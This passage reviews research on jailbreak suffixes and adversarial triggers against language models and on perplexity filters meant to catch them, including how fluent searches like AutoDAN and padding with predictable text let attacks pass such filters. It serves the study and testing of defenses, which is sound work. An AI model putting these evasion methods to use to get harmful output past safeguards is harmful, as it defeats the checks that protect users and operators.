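| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Particle swarm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them, was the best search under every set of rules, and going through the words in random order was the worst of these four. But random order under the HowNet rules succeeded far more often than particle swarm under the GloVe rules. If two papers had each published one of those results, a reader might have concluded that random order was the better search.

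The rules affected attack success more than the search did here. Moving from the GloVe to the HowNet rules raised every search's success by 42 to 54 percentage points, while the best and worst searches under any one set of rules differed by at most 24. However, these rules concern meaning as well as grammar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. Neither does *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, in which stricter rules on meaning and grammar together cut the success of synonym attacks by more than 70 points.

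To measure how much fluency alone weakens an attack, an experimenter has to run the same search twice on the same model with the same amount of compute, changing only the fluency constraint. The result applies only to that search method. A method that works poorly under constraints will miss the strongest fluent triggers, so the measured loss will be larger than fluency requires.

### The same attacks with and without a filter

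Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They ran several jailbreak attacks on ten chat models with 300 harmful requests, first without a constraint and then requiring the text to pass a perplexity filter. The attacks search for a new text for each request, so none of the results below is for a universal trigger. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

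The filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. In its simplest form, the probability of a token is the share of times that it followed the previous token in a collection of text:

$$p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})=\frac{\text{number of times }w_{i-1}w_i\text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times }w_{i-1}\text{ occurs}}.$$

Boreiko and colleagues trained their model on a trillion tokens. The filter computes the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens and rejects the whole text if any stretch is above a threshold, so an attacker can't hide a short run of gibberish in a long, predictable text. Because the model is a table of counts, anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection.

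Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity threshold at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. This is very permissive. If a model gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, every text would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000 and would pass. The counting bound therefore excludes nothing at this threshold. The filter can still reject a lot of text, because most random token pairs almost never occur in real text.

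The constraint modestly changed the average success rate over the ten models. The strongest attack fell from 0.89 to 0.82, and GCG from 0.28 to 0.24. A few of the weaker attacks did slightly better with the constraint. Since a constraint can't create better triggers, those gains must come from the search or from chance.

The losses are this small only if the attacker knows about the filter during the search. When Boreiko and colleagues applied the filter to texts from ordinary GCG, the average success rate was only about 0.01. (The paper prints an average of 0.09, but this is the sum of the ten models' rates.) That test overstates how much strength GCG must lose to pass the filter. Adapting the search to the filter lowered the success rate by about four percentage points, because texts that both work and pass are common enough for GCG to find.

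Even with the constraint, both GCG and the strongest attack also succeeded more often than the attacks designed to be fluent. The gap between ordinary GCG and any of those fluent attacks is therefore more than four points. For this filter, the constraint accounts for about four points of the gap, and the rest comes from other differences between the attacks.

However, the fluent attacks are designed to produce more natural text than this filter requires. The texts that passed the bigram filter still had very high perplexity under a neural language model, which uses much more context than one preceding token. Every pair of adjacent tokens in a text can occur somewhere on the internet even if the text as a whole makes no sense. The losses of seven and four points therefore come from avoiding very rare token pairs, and requiring readable text could weaken the attacks much more.

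The loss also varied widely between models. On Llama2-7b, a chat model from 2023, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.63, a loss of 19 points compared with seven on average. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, it fell below about 0.25. Replacing a very permissive filter with a somewhat stricter one therefore weakened this attack more than introducing the filter did, though a defender using the stricter filter would reject one ordinary text in twenty.

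Success rates can also hide a loss of strength, because an attack that succeeds by a wide margin can lose much of that margin and still count as a success. This may be why the strongest attack's success rate fell so little on average. On a model that is harder to attack, the margins are smaller, so the same loss of strength turns more successes into failures.

The same filter could weaken a universal trigger more than an attack text found separately for each request. An attacker who searches anew for every request needs only a passing text that works on that request, while a universal trigger has to pass the filter and work on most requests. Fewer texts of any kind work that broadly, so the filter is more likely to exclude all the best ones. We therefore can't tell from Boreiko and colleagues' results how much attack strength a universal trigger loses by being fluent.

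### The cost in computing

An attacker who must satisfy a constraint can accept a lower success rate or search for longer. Boreiko and colleagues separated the two by fixing the success rate at 0.62 on 50 requests and comparing the computation needed to reach it. Passing the bigram filter took 5.17 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and passing a neural perplexity filter took 2.34 × 10¹⁷, about 4.5 times as many.

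The success rates alone would make the two filters look equally easy to pass. Part of the extra computation for the neural filter may come from running the filter itself, since a neural model has to process the text, while a bigram model only requires looking up a few numbers in a table. The rest would come from testing more candidates before finding one that both works and passes.

Neither number is large in absolute terms. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a high-end graphics chip from 2022, would need about four minutes for the larger one. In practice it would take longer, because programs rarely reach peak speed. A filter that multiplies the attacker's computation by 4.5 is a useful obstacle only if the attacker is short of money or time, or has a limited number of attempts.

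More computation can also make an attack more fluent. In the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, under the GloVe rules, some of the fastest methods ranked a review's words by importance and replaced them in that order. One such ranking method needed 187 queries to the classifier per success and succeeded on 33.2% of the reviews, while beam search needed 5,546 queries and succeeded on 42.7%. On texts that every method had attacked successfully, the ranking method raised perplexity by 43.5% and beam search by 20.1%. Beam search used about 30 times as many queries, but it found ways to fool the classifier with fewer changed words, so its attacks were stronger and more natural.

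More searching can strengthen an attack only so much. Across all experiments except one outlier, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average. Once a search finds most of the attacks the rules allow, extra computing can't recover the strength lost to those rules.

Search time matters less for a universal trigger than for an attack on a single input. If a fluent search takes 4.5 times as long as an unconstrained one, an attacker who targets 1,000 inputs separately spends that extra time 1,000 times. With a universal trigger, the attacker spends it once and can then reuse the text without searching again.

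## How do perplexity filters work, and what do they catch?

A perplexity filter scores each input with a language model before the target model receives it, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The bigram filter in Boreiko and colleagues' experiment is one example. The filter's designer must choose a scoring model, a threshold, and how much text to average over. The attackers in the experiments below did not try to evade the filter, so these results show its best-case performance.

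### Scoring the whole input

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the entire input and compares it with a threshold. Comparing the average surprisal with the natural logarithm of the threshold gives the same result, so a perplexity threshold of 1,000 is equivalent to an average surprisal threshold of 6.91.

Because the score is an average, ordinary text around a trigger dilutes it. Suppose the trigger has $m$ tokens and the rest of the input has $n$. If we ignore the effect that each part has on the predictability of the other,

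$$\ln(\text{perplexity})=\frac{m\ln P_{\text{trigger}}+n\ln P_{\text{rest}}}{m+n},$$

where $P_{\text{trigger}}$ and $P_{\text{rest}}$ are the perplexities of the two parts. The table applies this to a gibberish trigger of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, placed after ordinary text with a perplexity of 20.

| Ordinary tokens before the trigger | Perplexity of the whole input |
|---|---|
| 10 | 794 |
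| 20 | 316 |
| 40 | 126 |
| 180 | 35 |
| 980 | 22 |

With 20 ordinary tokens, both parts have the same weight, so the perplexity of the whole input is the square root of 5,000 × 20, or about 316. With 980 ordinary tokens, it is 22, barely higher than the ordinary text's 20. No threshold could catch that input without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

The formula also explains a pattern in real attacks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) plotted the perplexity of jailbreak prompts against their length, and the longer prompts had lower perplexity. Each prompt was a request followed by an optimized suffix. The suffixes were similar in length but the requests varied, so longer prompts contained a larger share of ordinary text. This could lower their perplexity even if their suffixes were just as strange.

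A short trigger is hard to spot even in a short input. With the invented probabilities from the first section, "zoning tapping fiennes" has a perplexity of 10,000 on its own. Adding it to the front of a 20-token film review with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity of the whole input to only 56.

### Scoring short windows

A windowed filter avoids dilution by scoring short stretches of the input and using the highest score. For a window of $W$ tokens that moves along the text one token at a time, the score is

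$$\max_{t}\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}s(w_{t+i})\Big).$$

With a window of 10 tokens, the 20-token trigger above has a score of 5,000 no matter how much ordinary text comes before it.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead cut the text into separate chunks of 10 tokens. If a 10-token trigger is split evenly between two chunks, each chunk would have a perplexity of 316 instead of 5,000. A sliding window always lines up with the trigger at some point, and it needs no extra pass through the language model because the surprisal of each token stays the same and only the averages change.

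Short windows can flag harmless text, because it also contains short runs of improbable tokens, such as a foreign surname or a part number. In the next table, the harmless text has three such tokens in a row, each with a surprisal of 11, and the attacked text has the 20-token trigger. Both texts are 1,000 tokens long, and their remaining tokens have a perplexity of 20.

| Window | Highest score, harmless text | Highest score, attacked text |
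|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| 10 tokens | 220 | 5,000 |
| 20 tokens | 66 | 5,000 |
| 40 tokens | 36 | 316 |
| Whole input | 20 | 22 |

At a threshold of 1,000, windows of 10 or 20 tokens flag only the attack. A window of five also flags the surname, and a window of 40 misses the attack. The best window is therefore about as long as the trigger, whose length the defender doesn't know in advance. A window of 10 works well for 20-token triggers but not for the three-word triggers that Wallace and colleagues used against classifiers. Next to ordinary text, "zoning tapping fiennes" would score at most about 240, almost the same as the harmless surname.

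A long input also has more windows, so it has more chances to exceed the threshold by accident. If one harmless window in 1,000 does so, a 10-token prompt with a single window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 1,000-token prompt with 100 separate windows has a 9.5% chance, assuming the windows are independent. A threshold tuned on short prompts will therefore flag too many harmless long ones.

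### Removing suspicious words

Flagging an input leaves the defender to decide what to do with it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, tried to remove the trigger and let the rest of the input through. They built the method against backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a planted word appears. Universal triggers work on models that nobody has tampered with.

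ONION first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence with GPT-2. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what is left. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i=p_0-p_i.$$

A large positive score means the sentence reads more naturally without the word. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. For example, deleting the planted word "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" restores an ordinary sentence.

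Qi and colleagues tested ONION on LSTM and BERT classifiers for sentiment, offensive language and news topics, using five kinds of backdoor. It lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.99 points. Those are good results for classifiers of that period, but the reduction in attack success varied widely. When the planted trigger was a whole sentence instead of separate words, it ranged from 22 to 63 points.

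In Qi and colleagues' test on one BERT sentiment classifier with rare words as triggers, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 attacked sentences. The attack succeeded on 18% of those and on all of the other 222, where the trigger remained. ONION also removed an average of 0.63 harmless words from each clean sentence, most of them rare. One was "soccer", which scored 86.90. The planted word "mb" scored 86.88 in another sentence, so no threshold could have removed "mb" and kept "soccer".

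A planted word's score also shrinks as the text around it gets longer. If a word with a surprisal of 11.5 is planted among 10 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, deleting it lowers the perplexity by about 23. Among 200 such tokens, deleting it lowers the perplexity by less than 1. A long review would therefore need a much lower threshold than a single sentence.

ONION should be able to remove at least part of a gibberish universal trigger, because each word in it raises the perplexity. A fluent trigger is harder to remove, because deleting one word from a grammatical phrase usually makes it less natural, which gives that word a negative score. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for backdoors, where they expect ONION to struggle with inserted sentences that fit their context.

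### How many gibberish jailbreaks do the filters catch?

Alon and Kamfonas ran the first of two 2023 tests on jailbreaks. They used GCG, the attack that replaces tokens in a fixed-length suffix, to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. GCG optimized each suffix for a single request, so these were not universal triggers. For comparison, they collected 79 handwritten jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of every prompt.

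Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them were above 200, except those that still had the search's starting suffix, a row of repeated punctuation marks. Those prompts were below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, but they didn't work as attacks.

Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Most were single words or short phrases from conversations, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Perplexity could not be calculated for some one-word prompts, such as "yes" or "continue", because there was no earlier word to predict them from. These short replies would seem normal to a person reading the conversation, but the filter evaluated each one without the earlier messages.

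Very short prompts can't be GCG attacks, which consist of a full request plus a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas used this by training a classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of the prompt and its length in tokens. They compared it with plain thresholds using the F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to missed attacks:

$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{caught}}{5\times\text{caught}+4\times\text{missed}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

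| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. According to the paper's text, every miss was a human-written prompt, but the paper's table also lists the four missed GCG attacks. Both of the classifier's scores are consistent with these counts only if it raised exactly one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 harmless prompts in the test set.

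By the same calculation, the threshold of 1,000 raised at most about 165 false alarms on this test set, or 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas still call false positives a significant problem for plain filters. That is reasonable, because 165 false alarms would be nearly a third of everything the filter flagged, even in a test set with far more attacks than a real service would probably see.

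The classifier's result is unlikely to carry over to other triggers. Its training and test attacks came from the same program with the same settings, so all had long suffixes of similar length. A three-word trigger in front of a short film review has neither the length nor the overall perplexity that the classifier learned to recognize.

Jain and colleagues tested a whole-input filter and a windowed filter on 20-token GCG suffixes from an attack they describe as universal. They used five chat models from 2023, and each model computed the perplexity scores for its own filter. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without triggers. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any 10-token chunk.

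The whole-input filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others, and the windowed filter let through none on any model. Without a filter, the same attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

To measure false positives, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models. The table shows the share of these instructions that each filter flagged.

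| Scoring model | Whole-input filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The filters measure only how improbable the wording is, and a dangerous request can use very common words. By design, they flagged no plainly worded harmful requests, but they did flag about one in 16 or one in 11 ordinary instructions.

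### Choosing the threshold and the scoring model

The false positive rates of Jain and colleagues depend heavily on how they chose the threshold. A single unusual AdvBench request determines the threshold for each filter, which may be why the rates vary so much between models. AdvBench is also a narrow sample of what people send to a chat model, so a threshold that passes all of its requests can still wrongly flag instructions that contain code, tables or lists of names. The GCG suffixes may have been improbable enough for a higher threshold to catch them too, with fewer false alarms.

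A more common approach is to choose an acceptable false positive rate and then find the threshold that gives it on a sample of harmless inputs. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) did this for a filter with a 10-token sliding window, set to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The filter reduced the success rate of optimized-suffix attacks to nearly zero, at a much lower false positive rate than Jain and colleagues had accepted. But 0.5% of 600 is only three prompts, so a different sample could have moved the threshold considerably.

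The false-alarm rate will also hold only for inputs like those in the sample. Two-thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts came from a single collection of training instructions. A service whose users mostly write in Danish or paste error messages would see many more false alarms at the same threshold.

Jain and colleagues used the target model as the scoring model, which is convenient because it already computes the probability of each token while it reads the prompt. But the defender needs a new threshold for every model, and the company that runs the service must build the filter, because outsiders usually can't see those probabilities. A separate scoring model works in front of any chat model and can keep the same threshold when the chat model changes. Mura and colleagues compared the two options and found that certain separate models were better suited to detection.

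A more capable scoring model doesn't necessarily make a better filter. It usually gives harmless text lower perplexity, which allows a lower threshold, but it may also give some triggers lower perplexity. The filter's performance depends on how far apart the two sets of scores are, which a defender can only learn by testing. A small model also takes less compute to run on every input, and the bigram table that Boreiko and colleagues used takes even less.

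### Why a small false positive rate can mean mostly false alarms

Whether a false positive rate is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and the filter catches every one. At the whole-input filter's average false positive rate of 6.3%, it also flags about 63,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 630 flagged prompts is an attack.

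In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the filter catches a share $r$ of them and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of flagged inputs that are really attacks is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

At the 0.5% false positive rate that Mura and colleagues chose, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and 2% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. To measure a rate that low, a defender would need tens of thousands of harmless prompts typical of the service's own traffic.

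Refusing every flagged prompt is therefore impractical at the rates Jain and colleagues measured, and they call it untenable. They suggest applying other defenses to the flagged prompts, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. A false alarm then leads to extra computation or a moderator's review instead of a refusal. Running a second, more computationally intensive check on only the flagged 6.3% takes about a sixteenth of the computation needed to run it on everything. This works only for attacks that the perplexity filter flags, since the second check doesn't run on other prompts.

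### What gets through, and what guardrail software uses now

The clearest gap is in jailbreaks that people write in ordinary language. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 in its test set. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks that rely on role-play and similar framings, and tested defenses on six newer open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials. Those trials reuse a small set of prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different attacks would be. These jailbreaks are not universal triggers found by search, but they show that a text can be both fluent and harmful without being optimized against the filter.

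Guardrails are programs that check what goes into or comes out of a chat model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, describes perplexity filters as an early method that works only against unreadable suffixes like those from GCG. Later guardrails try to judge whether the request itself is harmful, and the most recent ones often have a language model reason about what the user wants.

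Perplexity checks are still in use, though. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the current documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes two, both of which use a version of GPT-2 to compute perplexity. One computes the perplexity of the beginning and of the end of any input longer than 20 words, and flags the input if either value is above 1,845.65. Checking only the two ends reduces dilution, assuming the attacker puts the trigger at one of them.

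NVIDIA reports that this check catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the catch rate follows from that choice. We would expect about 2 in 51 new attacks of the same kind, or 4%, to score below that threshold. The false positive rate is more useful. In the example with a million prompts, it would mean about 400 false alarms, and one in five flagged prompts would be an attack.

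The other check flags long, predictable text rather than gibberish. It divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags values above a threshold, which is 89.79 by default. For instance, an input with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 has a value of 100, so the check flags it. Many human-written jailbreaks are long stories or sets of instructions, so this check might catch some that an ordinary perplexity filter misses. In NVIDIA's test, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of harmless inputs. Many of the false alarms were long instructions of the kind developers give to a chat model.

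NVIDIA warns that both checks produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends them mainly as a faster and cheaper alternative to asking a language model whether each input is safe. The checks take about 0.1 seconds on average on a GPU, compared with 2 to 3 seconds on a CPU.

NVIDIA also offers a detector, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, that doesn't use perplexity. According to NVIDIA, it converts the input into an embedding and classifies the embedding with a large set of decision trees. On a public collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, it missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks and flagged 0.42% of the harmless prompts.

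Other companies have also replaced the threshold with a trained classifier, even when they still aim to detect nonsense. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* uses a model trained to tell meaningful English from gibberish, and the company warns that it sometimes flags valid text. A similar tool from Guardrails AI checks the chat model's output one sentence at a time. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2* is trained on examples to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones, not to look for gibberish specifically, so it can in principle flag a jailbreak written in ordinary English.

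## Does fluency-constrained search defeat perplexity filters?

Perplexity filters stop nearly all of GCG's gibberish suffixes when the attacker ignores the filter, but research on images shows that such results can be misleading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting images that an attacker had altered. Many failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, and the properties that researchers had thought intrinsic to altered images turned out not to be. Gibberish might likewise be a by-product of the first search methods rather than something a trigger needs. Testing this requires an attack whose search takes the filter into account.

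### An early test that favoured the filter

Jain and colleagues ran such a test in 2023, giving the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They used GCG to search for 20-token suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, and changed the loss to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

The first term is low when the chat model is likely to start complying with the request, and the second is low when the text is predictable. The experiments used six values of the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and measured success on 100 harmful requests.

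As the weight rose, the attack quickly got worse, until requests with a suffix succeeded less often than plain requests. The highest weight at which the attack remained effective was about 0.1. At that weight, nearly all attacks passed the whole-input filter, but only 20% passed the filter that scores 10-token windows.

Jain and colleagues also tried shorter suffixes at the same weight. The pass rates below are for 10-token windows.

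| Suffix length | Average success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The 10-token suffixes were best on both measures. A longer suffix allows more token combinations, but a search with a fixed budget can test only a tiny share of them, so the extra length may not help.

The table doesn't show how many suffixes both worked and passed the filter, which is what the attacker needs. At 10 tokens, the figure would be about 17% if the two were independent. It could be as low as zero if the suffixes that passed were the ones that had lost their effect, and it can't exceed 32%. Still, the 52% success rate at 10 tokens is well above the compliance rates without a suffix, which were 5% for Vicuna and 31% for Guanaco, though the attack largely failed at 20 tokens.

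Jain and colleagues blamed the weakness of text optimizers. They would have expected an image attack to satisfy both terms of such a loss easily, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. A text attack has to swap whole tokens and test thousands of candidates. They concluded that filters might work better against text attacks than they had against image attacks, but said a better text optimizer could change this.

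Finding a suffix that works and passes the filter proves that the filter can fail, but a search that finds none may have missed one that exists. The experiment therefore measured how well GCG copes with a perplexity penalty, and it couldn't show that the filter would stop a different search.

### A different search passes easily

Zhu and colleagues provided the counterexample in the same year with AutoDAN, which writes the suffix from left to right and considers readability at every token. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to read the request and suffix together but score only the suffix, so the request's ordinary words couldn't dilute the score. They set the threshold at a perplexity of 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts.

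The table shows how often universal suffixes worked on new requests after this filter. The first column of results is for plain requests.

| Chat model | No suffix | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% | 95.5% |

The perplexity filter reduced ordinary GCG's success rate from at least 96% on each model to zero. AutoDAN's success rates were the same with and without the filter.

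A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped. On Vicuna, the AutoDAN suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for user prompts was 126. To push the attack's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

The comparison between 12 and 126 probably overstates the attack's fluency a little. Each suffix came after a request that made its words easier to predict, whereas a user's prompt usually has nothing before it. The scoring model was also a larger relative of the Vicuna model used in the search. But suffixes found on Pythia, an unrelated model, had a perplexity of 63 under the same scorer, still below the median for user prompts, so the low perplexity doesn't depend entirely on scoring suffixes with a related model.

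GCG with the perplexity penalty got past the filter and succeeded 69.6% of the time on Guanaco, compared with 21.1% on Vicuna, so a weak optimizer may not fully explain the low Vicuna figure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Guanaco is easier to jailbreak, which would leave the search more room to satisfy the perplexity term. Chance may also contribute, because each figure averages only five runs. Two or three suffixes that happened to fall below the threshold could account for most of the gap.

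Jain and colleagues' attack faced a harder task because they searched on two models at once and their stricter filter scored short windows. Zhu and colleagues scored only whole suffixes, so a short run of improbable tokens could be averaged out. AutoDAN's search penalizes every improbable token, so it probably produces few suffixes with such runs, but without a windowed test we can't say how many AutoDAN suffixes a windowed filter would catch.

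A defender might also flag text that is too predictable. AutoDAN still succeeded more than 60% of the time when the filter flagged nine in ten ordinary prompts, so most of its working suffixes must have been more predictable than the flagged prompts. A second, lower perplexity limit could therefore catch many of them while flagging fewer than one in ten ordinary prompts. An attacker could respond by giving fluency less weight in the search. Most ordinary prompts have a perplexity between 12 and 884, and a suffix in that range would pass both limits.

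### Hiding gibberish from an average

AutoDAN passes the filter because its text is predictable. An attacker can also keep the gibberish and make the filter's average misleading. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, using a deliberately harmless rule that a chat model must never output the word "purple". A program can check this rule exactly, so the results don't depend on judging which replies are harmful.

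Kim and colleagues trained three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid the word "purple", using questions that invite it, such as which basketball team wears purple. On 285 new questions, all three models avoided the word every time. The researchers then used GCG to optimize universal suffixes on ten questions. With these suffixes attached, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A whole-input perplexity filter, with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any ordinary question, restored the defense's success rate to 100%.

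The adaptive attack put a passage of very predictable text before the question and the gibberish suffix. The table shows how often the defense still prevented the word.

| Chat model | Ordinary GCG suffixes | With predictable text added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 24.2% |

Almost all of the padded prompts had a lower perplexity than any ordinary question, so the filter probably didn't block the 24.2% of attacks that failed against Llama-2-chat. More likely, the added text sometimes weakened the suffix.

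Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack, because they left two relevant kinds of filter untested. A windowed filter would still score the long run of gibberish separately, and the padding wouldn't change that score much. The second of NVIDIA's two checks is designed to detect prompts that are both unusually long and predictable, as these were. The experiment is strong evidence against averaging perplexity over the whole input, but it provides little evidence about fluent triggers, because the suffixes were still gibberish.

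### More recent attacks

Later attacks have also passed perplexity filters on newer models. The universal suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) lost almost none of their effect on 13 open-weight models when a perplexity filter checked the whole input, although the same filter stopped nearly all GCG suffixes. Most of the very short suffixes that *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generated for individual requests still worked on a Llama-3 model behind a perplexity filter.

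Neither result settles what a filter could do if it scored the suffix alone, without the request to dilute it.

### Why predictable text can still be harmful

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to the scoring model, but an attack's success depends on how the target model responds to it. Kim and colleagues point out that an input filter doesn't act on the output, so attackers can look for inputs that pass the filter and still produce the forbidden response.

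Let $A(t)$ be the success rate of trigger $t$ across many inputs. If the filter scores the trigger alone, with threshold $\tau$, the best an attacker can do is

$$V(\tau)=\max_{t:\ \text{perplexity}(t)\le\tau}A(t).$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ can't raise $V(\tau)$, but the defender can't lower $\tau$ very far without rejecting ordinary text. The filter doesn't reduce $A(t)$ for triggers that pass, because $A(t)$ depends entirely on the target model. One effective trigger below the threshold is therefore enough to make $V(\tau)$ high, even if nearly all effective triggers are gibberish.

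There are reasons to expect some overlap. Classifiers learn accidental associations between ordinary words and labels, which is how "nobody" became a universal trigger. The connection is closer in chat models, because their developers train them to follow readable instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that many AutoDAN suffixes moved the request into a fictional setting, another language or computer code, or asked for the answer in a very specific format. People use the same strategies in handwritten jailbreaks, but the search had no examples to copy. It rewarded only readability and compliance, and it produced text that a chat model would treat as instructions.

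However, an attacker may be unable to find an effective fluent trigger even though one exists. This is the best argument for the filter, and the results of Jain and colleagues fit it. Guessing the key to an encrypted file is hopeless because a wrong key gives no hint about the right one. But a suffix that almost works makes compliance a little more probable, and the attacker can measure that and continue from there. AutoDAN shows that this feedback was enough for a universal attack on the 2023 models, even with the fluency requirement.

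Under this argument, a perplexity filter could still protect a well-defended model. Suppose a chat model refused harmful requests no matter what readable text followed them, but gibberish could still make it comply. A perplexity filter would then stop the only attacks that worked. A filter's effectiveness therefore depends partly on the model it protects, and one that fails with Vicuna might be useful with a model that has better safety training.

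### Is detecting attacks as hard as resisting them?

A mathematical result for classifiers gives another reason for doubt. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that withstands every attack within some distance can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within half that distance. In that sense, detection is nearly as hard as correct classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

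Here, the detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier works as follows on an altered input $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
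2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, look for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and use the label of $x'$.

The second step always finds something, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other $x'$ first, but this does no harm. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most

$$d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

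and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label.

For text, we could define distance as the number of replaced words. A detector that is robust to four replaced words would then give a classifier that is robust to two, but the classifier would be very slow. With a 10-word review and a vocabulary of 20,000, there are about 18 billion ways to replace exactly two words, and the classifier might have to run the detector on all of them.

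Tramèr used the proof to check claims about 14 published image detectors by working out what kind of classifier each one implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, in a setting where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Tramèr says such claims arose mainly because most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The early tests of perplexity filters on GCG suffixes had the same weakness.

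One limit of the proof is that the classifier it produces is too slow to use, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr thinks extra computation is unlikely to make such a difference, because robust image classifiers seem to be short of training data rather than computing power. This judgment is based on image research and isn't part of the proof.

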